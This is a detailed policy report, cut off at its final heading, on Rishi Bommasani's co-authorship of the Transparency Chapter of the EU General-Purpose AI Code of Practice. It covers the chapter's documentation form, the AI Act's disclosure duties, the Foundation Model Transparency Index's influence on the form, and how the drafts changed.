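# Rishi Bommasani and the Transparency Chapter of the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

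## The Code of Practice and Bommasani's role in drafting it

Rishi Bommasani is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies the effects of AI on society and how governments might regulate it. From September 2024 to July 2025, he was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document AI companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. He and Nuria Oliver, a Spanish AI researcher, wrote its Transparency Chapter, which covers how a company should document its models, and theirs are the only names on the chapter.

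Bommasani is a senior research scholar at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and Society Lead at the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford HAI, *Rishi Bommasani*). He leads the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), lists him as last author.

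### The legal duty

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct tasks and which other firms can build into their products. The company that places such a model on the EU market is its provider. Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to draw up technical documentation, keep it current and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. National competent authorities, the member states' regulators, can get it only through the AI Office. Article 53(1)(b) requires providers to inform downstream providers, the firms that build the model into their AI systems. Annex XI lists what the documentation for regulators must contain, and Annex XII lists what downstream providers must receive. Models under a free and open-source licence are largely exempt from these duties unless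 they carry systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

These duties are general, and under EU product law, European standards bodies normally turn such duties into specific instructions. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that standards would have taken far longer than the twelve months before the duties began to apply. Under Article 56, the AI Office must therefore encourage and facilitate codes of practice for use until standards exist.

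A code is legally weaker than a standard. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, whereas a signatory of the Code gets only a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. Oliver and Bommasani (2025) concede in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* that adherence is not conclusive evidence. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 28 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

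The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. Had the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act. The underlying duties apply to providers whether or not they sign the Code. In its answers to questions about the final version, the Commission said that enforcement with fines would start on 2 August 2026, and that providers would have another year for models already on the market before August 2025.

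### What Bommasani had already written about the Act

Bommasani had published his views on the law before this work. In June 2023 the European Parliament agreed its negotiating position on the Act, the first formal EU position to cover foundation models (the term researchers tend to use for general-purpose AI models). A day later he and his Stanford colleagues released an assessment of how well the major providers met its requirements. In December 2023, as the final negotiations closed, the Stanford group published a compromise proposal. It would have applied the heavier duties to models with a demonstrated impact on the market, whereas the Act uses training computation as its default test. The group also proposed public disclosure, access to models for independent auditors, and a channel for users and other outsiders to report harm.

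On the day the Act entered into force, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues published *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the final text. They split the obligations on general-purpose AI models into 25 requirements and coded each by whether the provider had to disclose something or do something, whether any disclosure went to governments, downstream providers or the public, and which of four classes of provider it bound. Most of the requirements were disclosures to governments or downstream providers, and in most cases the same information was due to both. Only one was a disclosure to the public, the summary of training data required by Article 53(1)(d).

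Bommasani and colleagues found that Parliament's text, their own proposal and the final Act largely agreed on what providers should disclose, but they objected that so few people would see the disclosures. This made it "much less obvious how the information that companies disclose will translate into action", they wrote, and they doubted that accountability would grow much. They also regretted that the Act had no third-party access for researchers and no adverse event reporting.

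The complaint is fair, but it rests on reasoning about how disclosure works, and they offered no evidence that regulators do less with a document than the public would. Regulators can impose fines. According to the same analysis, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is greater, which is more than Parliament had asked for. Whether private disclosure works would then depend mostly on whether the AI Office asks for the documents and acts on them.

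### Thirteen unpaid drafters

Two days before that analysis appeared, the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited academics and other independent experts to help write the Code by leading four working groups. The first would handle transparency and copyright for all providers. The other three would divide up systemic risk: identifying and assessing it, mitigating it by technical means, and managing it inside companies. Applicants had to show that they had expertise in at least one of these topics, could run a large consultation, and had no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. The posts were unpaid. Civil society organisations needed a presence in the EU to take part, but individual experts did not, so a Stanford researcher was eligible.

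According to CSIS, the AI Office at first leaned towards a closed process and opened it up after public and political pressure. Around 1,000 participants joined the first plenary on 30 September 2024. More than two thirds were academics and individual experts, 21% came from industry and 4% were model providers. The Commission named the 13 chairs and vice-chairs the same day. Three of them worked at Stanford: Bommasani, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and the doctoral candidate Anka Reuel.

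A week before the Commission announced the chairs, three members of the European Parliament asked how it was choosing them and how they could deliver an adequate text in so little time, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*. The three were Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, who belonged to different political groups. The Commission had not replied when it announced the names, according to Kroet (2024) in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* adds that the three had questioned the leaders' international expertise.

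The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Code, although their formal role was limited to moderating discussions, synthesising participants' submissions and redrafting the text after each round of comments. The Commission's press release of July 2025, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, credits the Code to "13 independent experts". Alexander Peukert, the German law professor who co-chaired the copyright work, has written that the chairs, unlike the people who run European standards groups, had no duty to reach consensus, and that they adopted rules which some or even most participants rejected.

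The chairs' freedom was limited. The AI Office picked them, ran the consultations, gave them legal advice and then helped judge the result. They could not give the Code legal force, and it would have been worthless if no provider would sign it. Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to the plenary that everyone attended. Caroli guessed at the outset that the frank exchanges would happen in these workshops and that the rest of the process might matter less. The AI Office had promised to share minutes of the workshops with all plenary participants, which would have let the others see what providers were asking for.

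Having outsiders draft the Code also drew a constitutional objection. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for debate on constitutional law, published an argument that the drafting process conflicted with EU procedural requirements and that the Commission would overstep its implementing powers if it approved the third draft unamended. This objection seems stronger against an implementing act that gives the Code general validity than against a document that companies choose to sign.

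### Two halves of one working group

Working Group 1 covered two largely unrelated subjects, the technical matter of documenting models and the legal matter of copyright compliance. Article 53(1)(c) requires a copyright policy even from open-source providers, whom the Act exempts from the documentation requirements. The AI Office therefore appointed a separate co-chair and vice chair for each subject from the start. The Commission's announcement, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), lists Oliver as "Co-Chair (Transparency)" and Bommasani as "Vice Chair (Transparency)". Peukert was co-chair for copyright, and Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was vice chair.

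By March 2025 the transparency and copyright sections were separate documents. Oliver and Bommasani signed the opening note to the transparency section of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) without their copyright colleagues. The Commission now describes the finished Code as "three separately authored chapters". The original plan included a coordinating chair to keep all the groups' texts consistent, but Peukert reports that the AI Office never appointed one. He thinks this added to the fragmentation.

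The call had also assigned the group a third subject, the public summary of training content, but the AI Office wrote the template for that summary itself. On its process page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission says only that participants in the Code could comment on its preliminary ideas. As a result, the only public disclosure Bommasani had counted in the Act fell outside the chapter he was writing. That left the chapter with the documentation for regulators and downstream providers, and he had doubted in August that this documentation would be useful. The finished chapter only encourages signatories to consider publishing it more widely.

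### His title

Bommasani's title was Working Group 1 Vice-Chair. He used it when he and the other 12 signatories signed the opening statement to the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). The same title appears beside his name in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024, in the main document of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and on the front page of the final chapter. Oliver is listed as Working Group 1 Co-Chair in all four. In the introductory note to the final chapter, the two call themselves "the Chair and Vice-Chair of the Transparency Chapter", which makes Oliver Chair rather than Co-Chair.

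The titles can be confusing because people often use "the chairs" to mean all 13 experts. Bommasani's own online biography calls him "an independent expert chair" of the Code, which is accurate only in that loose sense. The distinction between chair and vice-chair may not have meant much in daily work, since the AI Office's call describes one set of tasks for both. The titles also don't show how he and Oliver divided the writing.

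### The confidentiality declaration

Neither of them is free to explain it. Peukert has disclosed that all the chairs had to sign a confidentiality declaration. It forbids them to reveal details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, five years after publication, unless the AI Office gives written approval to lift it sooner.

Some information about the drafting is public despite the declaration. Peukert kept a public log of his contacts, Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*, which has 34 entries. He met OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft during the drafting, and he discussed the final version with the governments of Germany, Italy and Finland in the last week of June 2025, about two weeks before publication. The log covers only the copyright work, and it records who met and on what subject, but not what anyone said or what changed afterwards.

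So an outsider cannot learn who first proposed a given item in the Transparency Chapter, which of its two authors worded it, what the AI Office's lawyers struck out, or what a provider conceded in a workshop. Until 2030, anyone tracing Bommasani's influence can only compare the public drafts, the final chapter and his earlier publications. Even if the chapter contains something he had long asked for, Oliver, the AI Office or one of the thousand participants may have wanted the same thing, or the Act's annexes may already have required it.

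## What the chapter requires companies to document

The finished Transparency Chapter is a few pages long. It has one commitment, to document the model, and three measures that set out how. Most of the substance is in its appendix, the *Model Documentation Form* (the Form), which lists every item a company must record and who may see it.

### The three measures

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must have documented at least every item in the Form by the time it places a model on the EU market. It can fill in the Form or use another format. When something relevant changes, such as when the company releases an updated model, it must revise the documentation and keep the old version. Oliver and Bommasani count the 10-year retention period from the model's market release, so documentation replaced nine years after release must be kept for only one more year. A company that becomes a provider by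 fine-tuning someone else's model has to document only its own changes.

Measure 1.2 requires a signatory to publish contact details that the AI Office and downstream providers can use to request the information. The chapter does not require a company to make anything else public.

Companies give the AI Office this documentation only when it asks. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and the AI Office may ask for items in the Form only if they are strictly necessary for its work at the time. The chapter sets no deadline for the reply because the AI Office sets one in each request. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office may also open a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request. It can ask for information beyond the Form if it needs more. It can also make requests on behalf of a national competent authority, particularly when the authority is checking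 a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, that was built on another company's model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have drafted their documentation already.

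Signatories should give downstream providers their share of the Form without being asked. Downstream providers can also request further information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet their own duties under the Act. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days, except in "exceptional circumstances", which the chapter doesn't define. This duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets and intellectual property, so the signatory has grounds to resist the more revealing requests. A downstream provider that thinks a model provider has broken the rules can complain to the Commission, which described the procedure in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

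Measure 1.3 requires signatories to control the records for quality and integrity, retain them as evidence of compliance, and protect them from unintended alteration. The chapter encourages them to follow established protocols and technical standards but names none. It also does not require an outside audit, so unless the AI Office checks a company's entries, the only assurance that they are accurate comes from the company itself.

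### What the Form contains

The Form has eight groups of items. The first, general information, covers the provider's legal name, the model's name and versions, its release dates, any earlier model it derives from, and evidence that the model is authentic, such as a secure hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. The second, model properties, covers the architecture, the main design choices, the kinds of input and output the model handles, their maximum sizes, and the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training. The Form recommends 20 words for the description of the architecture and 100 for the design.

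The group on distribution and licences covers the channels through which people can get the model, how much access each channel gives, the licence, and any extras such as training data or code. The group on use covers the acceptable use policy, the kinds of AI system the model suits, and the hardware, software and other technical means needed to build it into a product. For intended uses, a provider can describe either what the model is for or which uses the provider restricts, so correct answers from two companies could still be hard to compare.

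The Form recommends 400 words on the stages and methods of training and another 200 on why the company made its key choices. Its sample answer describes a model that starts from random weights, learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and then trains further on human preferences. That description would fit a great many chatbots, so a company that wrote at this level of generality would reveal little that its competitors don't already know.

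The group on data has the most items. Providers tick boxes for where the data came from: web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, users, synthetic data or other means. They then describe how they obtained, selected and cleaned it, and what subjects, regions and languages it covers. They also give the number of data points used for training, testing and validation. Two further entries cover methods to detect unsuitable sources, including illegal content, and methods to address identifiable biases. Both entries include the words "if any", so the Form doesn't oblige a company to do anything about bias.

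The last two groups are computation and energy. A provider reports how long training took, how many operations it used and how much electricity it consumed, and explains how it measured or estimated the last two. If it can't estimate the electricity because a hardware or cloud supplier hasn't provided critical information, it can enter "N/A" but should disclose what is missing. For inference (running the finished model), the Form uses computation as a stand-in for energy, because energy use also depends on things other than the model. The provider chooses a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and reports the operations needed. Companies may choose different tasks, so the figures will be hard to compare unless the Commission sets common measurement methods, which it can do by delegated act.

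Surprisingly, the Form has no line for test results or known limitations, even though, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the technical documentation must include "the results of its evaluation". The Form probably omits them because it follows Section 1 of Annex XI, which applies to all providers. In Springlex's *Annex 11*, evaluation strategies and results are the first item in Section 2, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Oliver and Bommasani leave Section 2 to Measure 10.1 of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter. A downstream provider that wants test results for a model without systemic risk may therefore have to use the 14-day procedure.

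### Who sees what

Boxes beside each item on the Form show whether it is meant for the AI Office, national competent authorities or downstream providers. All three may see the basic facts about the model and its uses. Only regulators may see the descriptions of the training process, the selection of data, and the computation and energy figures. The hardware, software and integration requirements go only to downstream providers, because they have to make the model work. It is harder to explain why the maximum input size goes to both the AI Office and downstream providers, while the maximum output size goes only to downstream providers.

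For four facts, the Form also varies the precision by recipient. Suppose a company has trained a model with 73 billion parameters on 5.4 trillion tokens, using 2.4×10^24 operations over 60 days. The recipients would get the following:

| Fact | AI Office | National competent authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.3×10^10 | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 5.4×10^12 | 5×10^12 | Nothing |
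| Training operations | 2.4×10^24 | 10^24 | Nothing |
| Training time | 60 days, plus hardware days | 1 to 3 months | Nothing |

The AI Office receives each number to at least two significant figures, except training time, which needs only one. Training time in hardware days is the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran, listed by type of chip. National authorities receive a range for model size, a range of months for training time, and other quantities to one significant figure or an order of magnitude. Downstream providers receive only the range for model size.

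Oliver and Bommasani don't say why the levels differ, but they do note that requests must be strictly necessary and that recipients must protect trade secrets under Article 78. A rationale can be inferred from these two requirements. The AI Office has to judge whether a model is above the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so it needs the actual number. An authority inspecting a recruitment tool would gain little from a second digit, and each additional recipient of an exact figure could leak it. Downstream providers are customers, and some may also be competitors.

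The Code, not the Act, introduced different levels of precision for different regulators. Article 53 of the Act describes a single set of documentation for the AI Office and the national authorities. Annex XI, in the copy published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists the number of data points, the computation and the training time but doesn't specify how exact they must be.

The size band given to downstream providers may fall short of what the Act requires. The minimum information listed in *Annex XII* includes the "number of parameters", which most naturally means a number rather than a range. The European Commission has nevertheless confirmed that the Code is adequate.

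A national authority can also work out more than the coarser figures state. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, if the model uses all its parameters on every token. For the invented model, that gives 2.4×10^24. An authority that knew only the size band and the rounded token count could still estimate the total at between about 1.4×10^24 and 3.3×10^24, a much narrower range than an order of magnitude. Like the AI Office, it also gets the energy used for training to two significant figures, and could use that to check the estimate if it knew the hardware.

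Downstream providers also don't automatically receive everything in the Form, which is a more practical problem. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a checklist for recruitment systems that rely on another company's model. They warn that gaps in what the model's provider passes on may make it harder for the system's maker to collect the evidence it needs to show compliance. This worry has some basis in the Form, which entitles the maker of a CV-screening tool to know the type and origin of the training data and how the provider processed it, but reserves the entry on biases for regulators. The toolmaker can request that entry separately, but would have to argue that it needs the information.

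### What stays private and who is exempt

Signatories don't have to publish any entry in the Form. Measure 1.2 encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation, in whole or in part, so a company that considers this and decides against it has done what the chapter suggests. The Form has no column for researchers, journalists, ordinary users or organisations that want to compare models before choosing one. Public bodies want such information. For example, *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 39 language models for use in German public administration and made provider transparency one of its criteria.

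The three measures also don't apply to most open-source models. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the parameters, including the weights, and information on the model's architecture and use. This provides some of the information the Form would, since anyone can count the parameters of a model they have downloaded. But a provider can meet these conditions without disclosing how much computation or electricity it used, or what it did about bias in the data, so those facts may go unrecorded for an exempt model.

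A provider whose open-source model carries systemic risk must prepare both the ordinary documentation and the additional material in Section 2 of Annex XI. Under the Safety and Security Chapter, published as *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), systemic risks should be documented in detail proportionate to those risks.

### The public summary of training data

Every provider must publish a summary of its training data, which is a separate document from the Form, though both describe the data. The Form is part of a voluntary code, but the AI Office's template for the summary is mandatory, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. xAI therefore has to use the template even though it didn't sign the Transparency Chapter. Open-source providers must also publish a summary, even if they are exempt from the documentation measures.

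The summary and the Form serve different readers. The summary is meant to help people exercise their legal rights, above all copyright holders who want to know whether a company trained on their work. In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the Commission requires a provider to list the large public datasets it used and the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Form has no such list, so the public should learn more about these sources from the summary than the AI Office would from a completed Form.

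On most other points the summary is vaguer. A provider that licenses data commercially from rightsholders need only say that it has such agreements and whether they cover text, images or something else. It doesn't have to reveal the mix of sources. The template offers three size ranges for text. The middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would cover both the invented model's 5.4 trillion tokens and a model trained on a thousandth as much text.

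Providers were slow to publish the required summaries of training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries up to 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from the major providers, although many of them had released updated models since the template appeared. The AI Office could not yet enforce the duty at that point.

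## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index shaped the Form

The Index was almost a year old when work on the Code began. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) broke transparency down into 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, on what a company tells the public about its main model. In the first two editions, 32 indicators covered what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 33 covered the model itself, and 35 covered its distribution and use.

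Each indicator has notes on what counts as an adequate answer, often including the unit and the number of significant figures. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. Points are given for disclosure, whether or not the disclosed practice is good. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* contains the company's scored answers for the 2025 edition. IBM got three points on human data work, including one on pay and labour protections, by stating that it had acquired no new human-generated data.

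Two researchers score every answer separately and settle their disagreements. They initially agreed on 85% of scores in 2023 and 2024 and 89% in 2025. The team then sends each company its scores and invites corrections. In 2023 all ten companies replied and eight contested some scores. In 2025 this stage raised the average score by 9.7 points, so a company's result depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering.

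The procedure can still let mistakes through. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the scorers recorded the training computation of IBM's Granite model as 240 trillion operations and awarded the point. That figure looks like operations per second rather than a total. The model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives about 2×10^23 operations, about 800 million times the recorded figure. IBM's 2025 answer, for a newer model, fits the same rule. The AI Office could run this kind of check on a completed Form in a few minutes.

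### From a scorecard to a questionnaire

In 2023, the team scored ten companies on public information it had found itself, and the average score was 37. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored 14 companies on the same 100 indicators, and the average rose to 58. The average fell to 41 in 2025, when the team scored 13 companies.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the last result on 9 December 2025. Transparency probably did decline, but the 17-point drop overstates the change. Wan and colleagues had made many of the indicators stricter and left only nine unchanged. They had also added companies that disclose very little, such as xAI and Midjourney. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some withheld kinds of information they had disclosed before, which is better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example,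 gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025.

The change of method in 2024 matters more for the Form. Early that year, Bommasani and seven colleagues proposed standard transparency reports for foundation models. For the 2024 edition, the team asked companies to fill in such reports themselves, covering all 100 indicators, instead of relying only on information it could find. Companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the rise in scores.

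In 2025 the team also supplied a sample answer for each indicator, and IBM followed the format of nearly all of them. The Form has much the same elements: a label, an instruction, and often a unit and a sample value. It adds recommended word counts and boxes showing which regulators or customers may see each answer.

### Units and sample tasks

The table compares the notes in the Index with the Form's instructions for the AI Office, which receives the most exact figures.

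| Item | Index, 2023 and 2024 | Index, 2025 | Form, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | One significant figure, e.g. 5×10^25 operations | The same | Two, e.g. 2.4×10^25 operations |
| Training energy | One, e.g. 500 megawatt-hours | The same, with an allowance for data a supplier holds | Two, e.g. 1.0×10^2 megawatt-hours, with a similar allowance |
| Model size | One, e.g. 500 billion parameters | The same | Two, e.g. 7.3×10^10 parameters |
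| Training data | One, e.g. 4 trillion tokens | The same | Two, e.g. 1.5×10^13 tokens |
| Training time | One, in weeks, days or hours | One, plus hardware time, e.g. 90 days and 4×10^4 H100 days | One, plus hardware time, e.g. 90 days and 4×10^5 A100 days |
| Inference | 100,000 tokens on 8 Nvidia A100s | The same | 100,000 tokens on 64 Nvidia A100s |

The inference row is the best evidence that someone drafting the Form borrowed from the Index. In 2023 the Index suggested that a company measure what it takes to generate 100,000 tokens on eight A100s, a widely used AI chip. The Form has the same sample task and chip, neither of which the Act suggests. By July 2025 the A100 was five years old and Nvidia had released two newer generations, so a drafter starting from scratch might well have picked a different chip.

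Asking for the hardware also makes more sense in the Index. A company has to disclose there how long inference takes, which depends heavily on how many chips it uses. The Form covers only the number of operations, which should be much the same on eight chips as on 64. Oliver and Bommasani say in a footnote that they limited the item to information that depends only on the model. Naming the chips might still help the AI Office check a measurement, but the request seems to be carried over from the Index's question about speed.

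Whoever adapted the example also changed the figures. The 2025 Index's sample answer has eight A100s performing 5×10^21 operations a second. IBM measured about 7.5×10^13 on one A100, so the sample figure is about eight million times too high and must be a placeholder. The Form's sample value of 5.1×10^17 operations is a total rather than a rate, and is at least possible for 100,000 tokens from an extremely large model.

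The other rows are weaker evidence. The Act already measures training computation in floating point operations for its 10^25 threshold. Megawatt-hours are an obvious unit for this much electricity, and a model's size is hard to state in anything but parameters. The instructions on significant figures are more distinctive, because Annex XI doesn't say how exact any number must be. But anyone with scientific training might have added them, and for most quantities the Form requires one more significant figure than the Index does.

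### What the Act already required

The Index and the Form may overlap only because both cover what the Act covers. Annex XI lists a model's architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, licence, training data, computation, training time and energy consumption. Oliver and Bommasani present the Form as a way to compile the information that the annexes require. A drafter who had never heard of the Index would have had to include all of these subjects, so their presence in both documents is almost no evidence of influence. A shared sample task is stronger evidence because the drafters were free to choose any task.

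Wan and colleagues claim more broadly that the 2023 Index was "incorporated into major AI policy efforts". Their first example is the Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose AI models. If they are right, the Index could have shaped the Form indirectly, through Annex XI. However, Bommasani co-wrote the paper, so this is the Index team's account of its own influence. Wan and colleagues also don't say which requirement came from which indicator.

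Negotiators could have used the Index, but they had little time, because it came out in October 2023 and they reached a deal on the Act that December. The Stanford group had also graded companies against Parliament's draft requirements in June 2023, so some of the Index's subjects may have come from the draft Act rather than the other way round.

Even where the Form looks clearly borrowed from the Index, the similarity doesn't show who proposed the borrowing. Bommasani is the obvious candidate because he led the Index and co-wrote the Form, but the Index was public, so anyone involved could have proposed a line from it. The drafters' confidentiality declaration runs until 2030.

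### Traffic in the other direction

Bommasani's team designed the 2025 indicators between January and March 2025, after the second draft of the Code and around the time of the third. Some similarities between the Form and the 2025 Index may therefore have started in the Code.

The 2025 Index has an indicator called "benchmarked inference", and the Form has an entry for the "benchmarked amount of computation used for inference". Both documents also have an entry called "model dependencies" for any earlier model from which the new one derives. The 2024 Index had an indicator called "additional dependencies", but it covered things like search engines and software tools.

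Training time changed in the same way. In 2024 a company had to disclose only how long training lasted. The 2025 indicator also requires hardware time, with the type of chip. The Form includes both measurements, and both sample answers begin with 90 days. This could be a coincidence, since 90 days is a round three months, but together with the new hardware requirement it suggests that the same person worked on both.

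The allowance for missing energy data may have originated with companies rather than with the Index or the Code. Under the 2025 indicator, a company that can't estimate its energy use because a computing supplier holds the data still gets the point if it explains what it lacks and why. The Form makes a similar allowance. The 2024 indicator made none, and Wan and colleagues say they introduced theirs partly because of conversations with companies. Model providers also had workshops with the drafters of the Code, so they could have raised the same problem there.

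Wan and colleagues say outright that they followed the EU in one case, aligning the 2025 indicators with the categories in the AI Office's template for public summaries of training data. The Form refers providers to the same template for its definitions of data sources, which is why the two lists look alike. The AI Office published the final template only in July 2025, so the Index team presumably worked from a preliminary version.

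### What the Form leaves out

Much of the Index has no counterpart in the Form. For example, the 2023 and 2024 editions had indicators for who employs the people who label and write training data, where they live, what they earn, what instructions they get and how their employer protects them from harmful material. In 2025 the team merged several of these, and a company now has to give the pay, name every country with at least a quarter of the workers, and describe any protections. The nearest thing in the Form is a request to describe the "methods and resources used to annotate data". A provider could mention its workers there, but it does not have to say what it pays them.

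Carbon emissions and water use are also missing from the Form. An official could estimate the carbon emissions from the energy figure, as IBM did for the Index when it multiplied 757 megawatt-hours by the average carbon intensity of US electricity and got 295 tonnes. But a good estimate also requires knowing where the training took place, and the Form has no entry for that.

The Form covers almost nothing about what happens after a model's release, apart from distribution and intended uses. The 2025 Index covers how much people use a model, in which countries, for what kinds of task and through which products. It also has indicators for the largest business customers, the largest government contracts, and any assessment of the model's benefits. The 2023 edition covered effects on society more fully, with indicators for the affected market sectors and for how people could seek redress for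 harm, but no company scored on either of those two.

These omissions are weak evidence of what Bommasani wanted, because the drafters' task was to spell out duties already in the Act, and the annexes don't cover wages, emissions or numbers of users. Adding these topics would have given providers an easy reason to say that the Code went beyond the law, or not to sign it.

The Index and the Form differ most in their audience. The Index gives points only for public information. The Form goes to regulators on request, and part of it goes to downstream providers. Bommasani had criticised this arrangement in 2024. A company can therefore comply fully with the chapter and score nothing on the same subjects in the Index. Mistral signed the whole Code, yet it got none of the 34 points for the data, computing power and other resources behind its model.

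Google's answers to the 2025 Index help explain why companies accept disclosing information to the AI Office but refuse to publish it. Google declined to publish its training computation because competitors could combine that number with the parameter count and other facts to work out its methods. Google also signed the Code, so the AI Office can demand the number, but downstream providers, some of which compete with Google, don't receive it.

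### Whether signatories disclose more

Wan and colleagues compared the eight scored companies that had signed at least part of the Code with the five that had not. Signatories averaged 45.0 points and non-signatories 33.8, a gap of 11.2. Most of the gap came from the indicators on distribution and use, such as usage policies, which have little to do with the Form.

The grouping isn't ideal for judging the Transparency Chapter, because Wan and colleagues count xAI as a signatory even though it signed only the chapter on safety and security. With only 13 companies, the gap also depends heavily on one or two of them. If xAI, which scored 14, moves to the other group, the gap grows to about 19 points. If xAI stays where the researchers put it and IBM, which scored 95, is left out, the gap shrinks to about 4 points.

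The gap also can't be credited to the Code. The team chose each company's main model as of May 2025, and companies prepared their reports in May and June. The Code came out in July, in the middle of the project, and fines were still more than a year away. Wan and colleagues conclude that the policy had minimal effect on transparency by then. More likely, companies already inclined to disclose were more willing to sign.

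They did find one change in what a company wrote, and it was an effect of the Code's safety and security chapter. Google added harmful manipulation, which the Code names as a systemic risk, to its framework for managing severe risks.

Wan and colleagues expected improvement in later years from two sources. Companies might follow the chapter's encouragement to publish their documentation, if only to stay on good terms with the AI Office. They must also publish the summary of training data whether or not they sign the Code, and this legal duty makes the second prediction safer. A new edition could test both predictions now that the AI Office can impose fines, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still presents the December 2025 results as the latest.

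### Bommasani's two roles

For much of 2025, Bommasani was grading companies on their transparency while helping to write the rules for their documentation. In late April, when the Code was still unfinished, his team invited 23 companies to take part in the Index. Seven agreed to prepare reports, down from 14 in 2024, and all seven had also taken part that year. Microsoft declined, though it later signed the Code. Scoring began in July, the month the Code was published.

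The overlap creates two risks. A company that objected to part of the chapter was dealing with someone who would soon publish its score, and a drafter who wanted companies to sign had a reason to grade them gently. The published scores show little sign of leniency, since Mistral got 18 points after signing in full. Using two scorers and publishing each company's answers also limit one person's influence on the scores. The comparison of signatories raises a further problem because Bommasani was helping to assess the effect of his own work, though he and his colleagues concluded that the effect was minimal.

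Wan and colleagues disclose in a footnote to their discussion of the Act that Bommasani was an author of the Code and is a lead of the Index. Their conflict-of-interest statement doesn't mention the Code, although they describe the statement as "deliberately taking a more expansive view of conflict of interest". It covers ties to companies. Bommasani has had none with the companies scored, but his research centre and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, which the authors say did not affect the results.

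## How the drafts changed and who objected

Three public drafts preceded the final Transparency Chapter. The first two covered more subjects than the final version, and the third introduced the Form. The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Table of short descriptions | Table of itemised lists | The Form | The Form or another format |
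| Test results | For every model | For every model | Only for models with systemic risk | In the Safety and Security Chapter |
| Emissions and hardware location | Yes, as examples | Yes | No | No |
| Firms that label data | No | Names, with number and location of workers | No | No |
| Precision of training computation | Not set | Not set | Two significant figures | Two for the AI Office, order of magnitude for national authorities |
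| How long to keep old versions | Not set | Not set | 10 years from withdrawal | 10 years from market release |
| Time to answer downstream providers | Not set | Not set | "Timely" | 14 days |

### The first two drafts

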